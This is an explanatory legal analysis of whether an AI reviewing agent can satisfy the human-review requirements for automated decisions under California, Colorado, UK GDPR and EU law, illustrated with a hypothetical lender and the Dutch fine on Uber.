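# Whether an AI agent can count as the human reviewer that automated-decision laws require

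## Human review rules and the proposal to let AI do the reviewing

A human-in-the-loop rule is a legal rule that requires a human to take part in a decision that a machine makes or informs, or that attaches consequences to whether a human took part. Most of these rules concern significant decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan, a job or a benefit. The European Union has had such a rule since 2018, in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine on Uber to that article. The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The compliance date for California's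 rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) is 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Elser's *California's ADMT Regulations*.

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a surge of bills in US state legislatures that would add more human review requirements, mostly in healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. The bills differ widely in what the reviewer must do. Some would allow any kind of human review, while a California employment bill would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker.

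Firms can now use a second AI system in place of the human reviewer. Whether that system could count as the reviewer depends partly on what the reviewer has to do, which varies from rule to rule.

### What the human reviewer does

Suppose a lender's AI system, A, refuses 1,000 loan applications a day, and 100 of those refusals are wrong because the applicant met the lender's own criteria. (All figures for this lender are illustrative.) The refusals are significant decisions. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example. The guidance may still change, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

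Before a refusal goes out, a loan officer could review the file and decide whether the refusal should stand. The UK term for this is human involvement, and if it is meaningful, the decision no longer counts as automated. In its draft, the ICO asks for meaningful involvement in every case, so an officer who spot-checks 50 of 1,000 refusals a day leaves the other 950 automated. Approving an output without examining it, known as rubber-stamping, is not enough. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate after an automated process gives the candidate a low score, and the ICO does not treat that as meaningful involvement.

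Human involvement can free the lender from several legal duties. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) describes one role of human review in UK law as settling whether a decision is "solely automated" at all. A lender that makes solely automated decisions must explain them to applicants, hear their views, and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. In California, the state privacy agency, the CPPA, attaches notices, opt-outs and access rights to significant decisions that a business makes with automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and without human involvement. If a second AI system could count as the human involvement, the lender could avoid these duties without a human reading any file.

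An officer could also review a refusal after the applicant complains. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this human intervention and warns organisations not to confuse it with involvement. Intervention applies only after a solely automated decision, and only when the applicant asks. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the state's new act, which covers lending, gives people a similar right to request human review after an adverse outcome. But officers review few files on appeal. Suppose one refused applicant in twenty asks for review, and the wrongly refused ask no more often than the rest. Officers then open 50 files a day, about 5 of which contain a mistake, and the other 95 wrong refusals stand.

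Human oversight is a third job, and it is broader because the overseer monitors a system in use as well as its individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity, which technology may support, in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone studies results in bulk and then retrains or redesigns the system. At the lender, an analyst might notice that A has begun refusing self-employed applicants at twice last year's rate, trace the change to a misread income field and fix it. The fix helps next month's applicants, but it doesn't help the 100 people A wrongly refused today unless the analyst also reopens their files.

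Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, to carry out this kind of oversight for high-risk systems. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk systems in the act's Annex III, which include most systems that assess creditworthiness.

### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about AI often sort these jobs by whether the human is "in" or "on" the loop, but they use both terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the process can still produce a decision without the human. If it can't, the human is in the loop. If the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, modify or override them, the human is on the loop.

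An officer is a gate if A's refusals wait in a queue until the officer approves them, and a switch if the refusals go out at five o'clock unless the officer vetoes them. On an ordinary day the two arrangements may look identical, since the officer reads the same files in both. But when the officer is off sick, no refusals go out under the first arrangement, and all of them go out under the second.

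Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee careful review. An officer who approves every refusal without reading it is still in the loop, because the refusals would not go out without the approval. Baum and Laux use this point to compare the two European rules. The wording of Article 22 seems to call for a human in the loop, a requirement that perfunctory approval can satisfy. Article 14 calls for someone on the loop who is ready and able to step in. They conclude that good oversight by someone on the loop may protect people better than careless approval by someone in the loop.

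Appeals fit the scheme less neatly. The officer who hears an appeal cannot be a gate for the original refusal, which has already been made. But the reconsideration cannot happen without that officer, so the officer is a gate within the appeal. Baum and Laux allow for this because they hold that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the decision process.

### Why firms propose AI reviewers

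*The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) describes an AI agent as software that carries out tasks with limited supervision and chooses its own steps. While a chatbot can answer a question about a loan file, an agent can open the file, compare the bank statements with the stated income, look up a missing record and enter a new decision. An AI reviewer is an agent that examines another system's output and can confirm or change the resulting decision. The lender's AI reviewer, agent B, reads each refused application and A's output before the refusal goes out, and it can reverse the refusal.

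The lender is interested in B first because careful human review takes so much staff time. If a careful reading takes twenty minutes, 1,000 refusals take about 333 hours, or a full working day for 42 officers. Five officers would have only 2.4 minutes per file to finish in a day. Software can read all 1,000 files for much less than the wages of 42 people, and while the applicant is still looking at the screen.

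Emre Kazim made the general case for AI review in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI, so he has a commercial stake in the argument. He writes that a single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, while human checks remain manual, periodic and retrospective, so the damage has happened by the time anyone looks. He argues that agents make the problem worse, because a workflow with hundreds of steps leaves a record too long for a person to interpret. He proposes that a separate, independent AI system monitor the first. Humans would set the rules and thresholds, and could inspect the logs and reverse actions.

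Only some of this carries over to lending. Nobody can approve millions of card payments an hour by hand, but a loan refusal could wait until the next day, so the lender's problem is more one of volume and cost than of speed. Kazim also doesn't claim that the watching system is legally the human reviewer, so saying that B could fill that role goes further than he does. He keeps people responsible for the outcome and writes that there is "no accountability without humans".

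Letting AI do the reviewing is tempting because humans may not do it well. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias, and an officer with 2.4 minutes per file has a strong incentive to do so. Khan cites researchers who call the human in the loop "procedural theater" and a "comforting distraction". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Gaube and colleagues say that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real ability to prevent it.

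AI safety researchers have come to a similar idea through scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for humans to check unaided. The supervision often involves help from other AI systems. Much of this research gives a human an AI assistant but keeps the human as the final judge, whereas no human has the final say over B in an individual case.

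To state the proposal fairly, we have to consider how it affects the 100 people whom A wrongly refused. B reads every file in full and handles the thousandth exactly as it handles the first. If it catches 80 of the 100 mistakes and reverses few sound refusals, 80 people get loans they would otherwise have lost, whereas appeals would have put about 5 of their files in front of an officer. Most of them would presumably choose B over a tired officer with a quota, if those were the options.

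### The argument

A lawyer for the lender could turn this into a claim about the law as it stands:

1. The law requires competent review.
2. Competent review means interpreting the system's output, analysing it along with other relevant information, and having the authority to change the decision.
3. B does all three.
4. So B satisfies the law.

The three elements in step 2 come from California's test for human involvement, which the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims covers in *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

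The most obvious objection is that the lawyer leaves out the word "human" in step 1. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, quotes California's test as beginning "[h]uman involvement requires the human reviewer to" before it lists the elements. The law may well require both that the review be competent and that a human carry it out. If so, competence is necessary but not sufficient, and step 4 does not follow. The strength of the objection depends on whether "human" is a separate condition or merely reflects the fact that, until recently, only a human could have done the review.

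Step 1 also faces an objection from purpose. Besides reducing mistakes, lawmakers may have wanted applicants with unusual circumstances to be able to explain them to a person, or wanted a person to take responsibility for the refusal. An argument from purpose can also help B, since anyone who thinks the rules exist only to prevent wrong refusals will find step 1 close to the truth.

A critic of step 2 can say that the list is too short. The ICO describes its criteria for meaningful involvement as non-exhaustive and includes suitable training among them. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Colorado also requires that the reviewer not default to the system's output. B might meet these extra conditions too, but the lawyer would have to show that it does.

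Step 3 is partly a factual claim, and B may be bad at finding A's mistakes. If the two systems learned from similar data, they could go wrong on the same applicants, and B would then confirm most of the 100 wrong refusals even after reading each file thoroughly. The lawyer can answer that the law accepts human officers even though they miss mistakes too. That answer helps with step 3, where the comparison between B and an officer matters, but not against someone who rejects step 1 because of the word "human", since even a careless officer is human.

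The remaining dispute over step 3 is about authority. B can reverse a refusal because the lender's software will carry out its instruction. A critic may reply that authority requires more than access to a database, and that whoever holds it must be able to answer for its use. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports the UK regulator's position that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously. The lawyer can argue from this that the lender always answers for what B does, and the critic can argue that B's authority was never its own.

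A cautious lender might avoid arguing over whether B can count as the human reviewer by keeping an officer in that role and letting B do most of the reading. The officer would sign each decision with B's analysis on screen. The question would then be how much the officer could rely on B before the signature became a formality.

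## What the law asks of a reviewer

The lender's lawyer built the case for agent B on three elements from California's test. A lender with customers in Colorado, the UK and the EU would face other requirements, and meeting them would have different legal effects. Under California law, UK law and Article 22 of the GDPR, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to a decision if there is adequate human review before it is made. Colorado's rules can apply even if an officer read the file, and the lender must provide review to a refused applicant who asks for it. The EU's AI Act makes oversight a standing duty, and fulfilling that duty doesn't exempt the lender from any rules.

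### California

California's regulations define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisionmaking, or to substantially replace it. Under section 7001(e)(1), a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, the human reviewer must:

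1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The reviewer has to meet all three requirements. A loan officer who understands A's scores and reads the whole file does not qualify if only a manager can reverse a refusal. Under the third requirement, the officer must also be able to use that authority on the basis of their own analysis. An officer who may reverse a refusal only when A reports low confidence has some authority, but arguably not the kind the rule describes.

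If the officer meets the requirements for a human reviewer, the lender is not using automated decisionmaking technology for that decision, so it does not have to conduct a risk assessment or provide notices, opt-outs and access rights.

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition after proposing the regulations. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency proposed them on 22 November 2024, announced changes on 9 May 2025 and adopted the result on 24 July 2025. The first version also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisionmaking, so a lender could have fallen under the rules even if an officer made the final decision. The agency dropped that phrase and cut the risk assessment's language about evaluating the need for human involvement.

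Critics feared that a business could now escape the rules by adding a token human. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects the agency's replies to comments on the May text, records a request for a stricter definition. It would have required the reviewer to have sufficient time and resources as well as authority, and to examine a thorough description of the technology's logic from its developer. The agency refused, calling the existing definition a "clear performance-based standard" and replying that a business using ADMT cannot certify itself out of coverage. It reasoned that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources.

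That reply counts against a lender that gives five officers 2.4 minutes per file when a careful reading takes twenty. But the agency set no minimum time, and the lender could argue that some refusals are simple enough to analyse in two minutes. The reply is also only the agency's explanation of its rule. A court may give it weight, but the definition itself does not mention time or resources.

Businesses called "relevant" subjective and asked for "necessary" instead, warning that no human could review every piece of relevant information. They also suggested that a reviewer should only need the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, without reviewing each result. The California Privacy Protection Agency kept its wording, though it said the reviewer clearly does not have to analyse "all" information. So if A refused an applicant because of a recent bankruptcy, the officer could probably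 skip a year of grocery payments, but it would be hard to justify skipping a payslip that contradicts A's income figure. An officer who has the right knowledge but never opened the file has not met the second requirement.

Another commenter objected that the definition could cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency declined to exempt them. The duties apply to the extent that a business uses these agents as ADMT to make a significant decision about a consumer. This exchange was about agents that make decisions, and the commenter did not ask whether an agent could review those decisions.

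California has a second test, for appeals. A business that makes significant decisions with ADMT must normally let people opt out, but section 7221(b)(1) lifts that duty if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. This reviewer, too, must know how to interpret and use the technology's output. The business must explain how to appeal and let the consumer submit supporting information for the reviewer to consider. A lender that chose this route could let A refuse applicants without prior review. It would still have to honor their notice and access rights, because the appeal replaces only the opt-out.

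### Colorado

In Colorado, having an officer review each refusal would not exempt the lender from the rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to include technology whose output a business uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. The act's duties apply when the output materially influences what the act calls a consequential decision, which is one about access to things like credit, housing or a job. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance through a score or a recommendation. A's credit score would meet that test even if an officer made the final decision.

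The act does not cover tools that an individual uses only to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An assistant that sorts bank statements by month might therefore not be covered. If B told the officer to confirm or reverse the refusal, that would be a recommendation, and the lender would probably have to treat B as covered technology too.

When covered technology has contributed to an adverse outcome, the consumer can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". An adverse outcome can be a refusal or materially worse terms, such as a much higher interest rate. The review must come from an individual whom the business designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That individual must also:

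- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

The first of these goes further than California's wording. The act does not define "primary evidence", but the term most naturally means the underlying records, such as the payslips and bank statements. An officer who saw only A's summary would probably not meet this requirement.

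It is harder to tell when an officer has defaulted to the output. Suppose an officer upholds 97 of 100 refusals. The officer may have done excellent work if A was right 97 times, but probably deferred to A if it was right only 60 times. The act sets no maximum rate of agreement, so the lender would need other proof, such as notes on the evidence, that the officer reached an independent view.

The information requirement does not cover source code, model weights or other trade secrets. A lender that bought A from a vendor should have much of what the officer needs, because the act requires developers to document a system's known limitations and provide instructions for meaningful human review where applicable.

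The business must offer the consumer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. At the lender, 50 appeals a day at twenty minutes each would take about 17 hours, or the working day of just over two officers. That would be hard to call unreasonable for a business that refuses 1,000 people a day. If all 1,000 appealed, the lender would need 42 officers and would have a better argument that reviewing every appeal was unreasonable. Even then, the limit would only reduce how much human review the lender must offer, and a review by B still wouldn't count as a review by an individual.

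Colorado's act makes one exception for lenders, who need not send a second set of notices if the ones they send under federal credit law also include the information the act requires. This exception covers only the notice duties, so applicants can still ask for review. They can also ask the lender to correct wrong facts, but the act doesn't require corrections to predictions or scores. If A misread an applicant's income, the applicant could therefore get the figure corrected, but would then need the reviewer to reconsider the refusal.

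The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly ordered the attorney general to take public comment, hold at least one hearing, and adopt rules on the review right by that date. The rules could define "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the right, so a refused applicant who gets no review cannot sue under the act. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the business generally gets sixty days to fix it before enforcement.

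### The United Kingdom

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but it does say that anyone judging the question must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. For more detail, organisations have to look to the draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026. It lists five things that the human should do or have:

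1. assess and review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The human should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how the human was involved.

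A reviewer can have an "actual impact" while agreeing with the machine. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager acted on what the system flagged. The deciding factor seems to be that the manager could have decided otherwise.

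The fourth criterion requires more knowledge than California does. An officer might know exactly what a score of 540 means for an application without knowing how A calculates it. That could be enough to "interpret and use" the output in California, but probably not for a regulator that wants the officer to understand the system's logic. The ICO adds that profiling can make this difficult, because complex profiles are hard for a human reviewer to explain or challenge.

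The human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. The draft describes a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a human look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

The engineers who designed or built B don't count as human reviewers, because they did that work long before anyone applied. Someone who only types in the applicant's data doesn't count either. The guidance treats simple rules differently. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and software rejects the others, a human made the decision and the software merely applied it. The same is probably true of a lender's fixed rule against lending to anyone under 18, but it isn't true of A, which weighs each applicant's information and reaches a judgement.

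What an organisation calls its system does not determine whether the law treats its decisions as automated. *Inside Privacy's UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* summarises the regulator's findings on recruitment. Many employers described their automated tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were making the decisions.

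Failing the test now restricts a UK lender less than it used to. Erskine-Fox describes the 2025 act as moving from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The old Article 22 still governs decisions made before 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a lender that provides the safeguards can usually let A decide alone, but it faces tighter restrictions if the decision relies on sensitive information such as health data.

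The guidance is not final. The ICO (2026) consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's list of guidance in development, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare it. Ministers can also make regulations that change what counts as meaningful involvement.

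### The European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a business relies on contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Rijo defines automated decision-making by the lack of "meaningful human involvement", but Article 22 doesn't use that phrase or set a test for the reviewer.

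The test comes from guidelines that European data protection regulators finalised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, whoever oversees the decision should have the "authority and competence" to change it and should consider all the relevant data. The decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatic results to people without any actual influence on the outcome. When a person asks for intervention afterwards, the reviewer should thoroughly assess the case, including any new information from that person. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to read the article.

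An officer's review may also come too late. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the lender bought its scores from such an agency and its officers nearly always followed them, the agency would already have made the decision under Article 22, with no human involved.

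The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between its provider and the company that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

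Neither article requires someone to review every loan refusal. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit. An analyst who monitored A's overall behaviour and could switch it off might therefore satisfy the AI Act without opening an applicant's file, but the refusals would still be solely automated under Article 22.

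EU lawmakers postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### The tests compared

| Test and start date | Who reviews | What they must know | What they must examine | What power they need | When they act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
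| California, human involvement (compliance by 1 January 2027) | A human reviewer | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision based on their analysis | Before the decision is final |
| California, appeal (compliance by 1 January 2027) | A human reviewer | How to interpret and use the output | Information from the consumer, along with the decision | To overturn the decision | After the decision, on appeal |
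| Colorado, meaningful human review (1 January 2027) | An individual whom the business designates | How to conduct the review; the output's use, limitations, inputs and main factors | Relevant, available primary evidence | To approve, modify or override the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request |
| UK, Article 22A (5 February 2026) with the ICO's draft criteria | A human | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Before the decision takes effect, every time |
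| EU, GDPR Article 22 (25 May 2018) with the 2018 guidelines | A person acting for the business | Enough to be competent to change the decision | All the relevant data | Authority to change the decision | Before the decision, or afterwards on request |
| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (2 December 2027 for credit scoring) | Natural persons | The system's capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output | The system's operation, including anomalies | To override the output or stop the system | While the system is in use |

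The tests are most alike in the authority they require. Every reviewer in the table must be able to change the result or, under the AI Act, override it. The tests differ much more on timing. An officer's flawless review two days after the refusal could satisfy Colorado's definition and California's appeal test, but it would come too late to count as human involvement in the UK.

None of the tests requires the reviewer to catch a minimum number of mistakes. Even California's "performance-based" standard sets no minimum accuracy rate. Suppose a trained officer with full authority studies 100 wrong refusals and corrects only 30. The lender may well have met California's definition in all 100 cases, provided that the officer did the analysis. This makes the lawyer's job harder, because showing that B catches more mistakes than the officers do would not by itself show that B passes any of these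 tests.

### The Uber decision

The Dutch data protection authority enforced Article 22 when it fined Uber in August 2026, though by its account Uber had no reviewer. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights group, and the Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The fine covers conduct from 2018 to 2022.

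Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of drivers suspected of taking a needless detour to inflate the fare or of accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. A deactivated driver immediately lost all income from Uber.

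*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found these decisions to be automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The authority considered even the temporary deactivations serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The authority also fined Uber for not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

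Uber denies part of this. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and give drivers a chance to dispute suspensions. The two accounts are compatible on fraud, because the authority's finding concerns temporary suspensions, which Uber said were usually brief and were not made permanent without human review. They conflict on low ratings, where the authority says computers permanently deactivated some drivers and Uber says it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court had given a final judgment.

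The authority found against Uber even though drivers could dispute a suspension afterwards. That fits the wording of Article 22, which treats human intervention after an automated decision as a safeguard, not as proof that a human took part in making it. Colorado's act might not apply to similar suspensions. It covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which many drivers don't have, and it excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology.

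Since the authority found no human intervention, it did not have to decide how much a reviewer must know or read. The appeal could raise that question if Uber shows that employees looked at the permanent deactivations. The court may then have to consider what those employees examined and whether they could have kept a driver on the platform.

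## The word "human": whether the text leaves room for a machine

The lender's lawyer left the word "human" out of the first step of the argument for agent B. Even if B interprets A's output perfectly, reads every file and can reverse any refusal, the lender must still show that software can be a "human reviewer" in California, an "individual" in Colorado and a "natural person" under the EU's AI Act.

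### What the laws mean by the word

The list of definitions in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) covers dozens of terms but omits "human", "individual" and "natural person". The list in Colorado's act also omits "human" and "individual", and Article 22A of the UK GDPR does not define "human".

When a law leaves a word undefined, courts usually start from its ordinary meaning, and in ordinary English a program isn't a human. Courts also look at how the same document uses related words. In California, the "authorized agent" who files a privacy request for a consumer can be "a natural person or a business entity", so the agency named an alternative to a human being when it wanted one. Its cybersecurity definitions also distinguish accounts designed for an individual from accounts designed for use "only by a service, not by an individual".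 B would presumably log in through a service account. This also suggests that a program isn't a "human", but the evidence is modest because the agency was writing about account security, not reviewers.

Under Colorado's act, the reviewer must be an "individual" whom the business designates, while the business is a "person", a word that can include a company. The legislature also used "individual" for the people the decisions are about. If the word covered software, the act would have to protect software that applied for a loan, unless the word had two meanings.

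Colorado's 2026 act makes it hard for the lawyer to argue that lawmakers wrote "human" only because nothing else could do the reviewing at the time. The act exempts spreadsheets only if they leave the analysis to a human and run without machine learning, foundation models or large language models. The lawmakers therefore knew about language models and treated human analysis as something different. In California, a commenter raised AI agents before the agency adopted its rules, and the agency kept the word "human".

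The argument from history is stronger for the EU's GDPR, which dates from 2016, but the GDPR's different wording is an obstacle. Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely on automated processing". B's review is automated processing too, so a decision that A makes and B confirms is still solely automated. The lawyer would need to read "human" broadly only for the right to obtain human intervention, which comes later in the article.

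### Two natural persons

The EU AI Act is the most explicit. It defines a provider or deployer of an AI system as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", but *Article 14* gives oversight to "natural persons" alone. Even a company, which the law treats as a person for many purposes, can oversee a system only through the people who work for it.

Article 14(5) goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, at least two natural persons "with the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately verify and confirm the match before the stadium turns the visitor away. The article requires these natural persons to be competent as well, so competence alone can't make a reviewer a natural person.

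The requirement for two reviewers matters too, because if software qualified, the stadium might run B twice and claim to have met it. The article has no rule for whether two copies of one model count as two reviewers, or whether a copy with different instructions would count as a second. Lawmakers had no need for such a rule if they were counting people.

EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In those cases, lawmakers dropped the second person but did not offer a machine as a substitute. Brazil's lawmakers, by contrast, deleted "natural person" from the review right in their data protection law. That deletion would have had little point if the phrase already covered software.

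### Two technologies and no human

California's definition of ADMT supports a more direct argument against B. It is an inference from the text, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it:

1. ADMT is any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisionmaking, or to substantially replace it.
2. B processes personal information, such as payslips and bank statements, and uses computation to decide whether a refusal should stand.
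3. B does this in place of a loan officer, and the lender acts on B's output without a person reviewing it.
4. B is therefore ADMT.
5. By adding B to A, the lender has acquired a second automated technology and still has no human involvement.

The lawyer will object that step 3 assumes the argument's conclusion. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking only when it acts "without human involvement", and the dispute is over whether B supplies that involvement.

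The objection is fair up to a point, but the lawyer's reading would let a system serve as its own human reviewer. If any software with the three abilities in California's test counts as a human reviewer, the lender doesn't need B. It can have A make a second pass, in which A rereads the file along with its own score and may change the result. A can interpret its output, analyse it with the other relevant information and has the authority to act on that analysis, so the second pass would take A outside the definition. The lawyer might answer that a reviewer must be independent of the system it reviews, but California's test doesn't mention independence, so the lawyer would have to add a condition to the text while removing the word "human" from it.

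The lawyer's reading would also exempt the most capable systems while leaving simpler scoring tools covered. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected a similar reading when it dropped its separate definition of artificial intelligence. A commenter worried that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that ADMT "includes any technology" that meets the definition, and that the duties still apply when the technology uses AI.

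The regulations allow for several technologies in one decision. A business that uses "multiple ADMTs for a single purpose" may describe them in one notice. The agency's example is an employer that screens résumés with one program and evaluates applicants' voices, expressions and gestures with another. The example shows that two programs working on the same decision can both be ADMT, but it doesn't settle B's status, because neither program checks the other. The lender could tell applicants about A and B in a single notice, but it would have to explain the logic of both to an applicant who asked how it had reached its decision.

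Colorado's act also covers technology that only assists a decision, so the argument there doesn't depend on whether anyone replaced a human. B would be a second covered system, and after a refusal the lender would have to tell the applicant what role B played and how to request B's name, version number and developer.

### Reading the test by function

The best case for B starts with the agency's description of its definition as a "performance-based standard". In engineering, a performance standard specifies a result and leaves the method open. A building code might require a wall to resist fire for an hour without requiring brick. If California's test works this way, a reviewer qualifies if it interprets the output, analyses the file and can change the decision. A lender whose software does all of this has given the applicant what the rule was meant to secure, and it shouldn't matter that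 the reviewer isn't a person.

When a law reserves a role for certain people, courts sometimes interpret that role by its function. In 1981 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered an abortion law that required a "registered medical practitioner" to terminate the pregnancy. Under a newer medical method, nurses carried out much of the procedure. By three votes to two, the judges held that this was lawful if a doctor prescribed the treatment and remained responsible for it throughout. The majority avoided a strictly literal reading, which would have stopped hospitals from using the method in this way.

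But the doctor was still involved in that case, so the ruling is more useful to a lender whose officer directs B and decides each case than to one that lets B review the files alone.

The structure of California's test is a bigger problem for the lawyer. The test lists three abilities that a human reviewer must have, but it doesn't define a human reviewer as anything with those abilities. In the same way, an accountant who speaks Spanish doesn't qualify for a job advertised for a nurse who speaks Spanish.

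Another part of the regulations confirms that the abilities don't define "human". When a consumer asks how a business used ADMT, the explanation may have to cover a human who took part "in a manner that does not meet the requirements of 'human involvement'". For example, a clerk who approves refusals without opening the files would not meet those requirements but would still be a human.

The lawyer could still defend the functional reading by conceding that some humans lack the abilities but claiming that anything with those abilities qualifies. But then "human" would add nothing to "reviewer", and courts generally avoid readings that make a word redundant. The ICO's UK criteria are also written as a list of things that "a human should" do, so the same reply applies to them.

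The phrase "performance-based" also gives much weaker support for a machine reviewer when read in context. The agency used it in answering critics of token human review, to explain that a human's presence isn't enough. It would be strange to read a reply that asks more of the human reviewer as permission to remove the human.

### Inventors and authors

Courts have considered whether software can fill other roles that the law reserves for people, largely because of the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He applied for patents that named his AI system DABUS as the inventor, and for copyright in a picture made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine.

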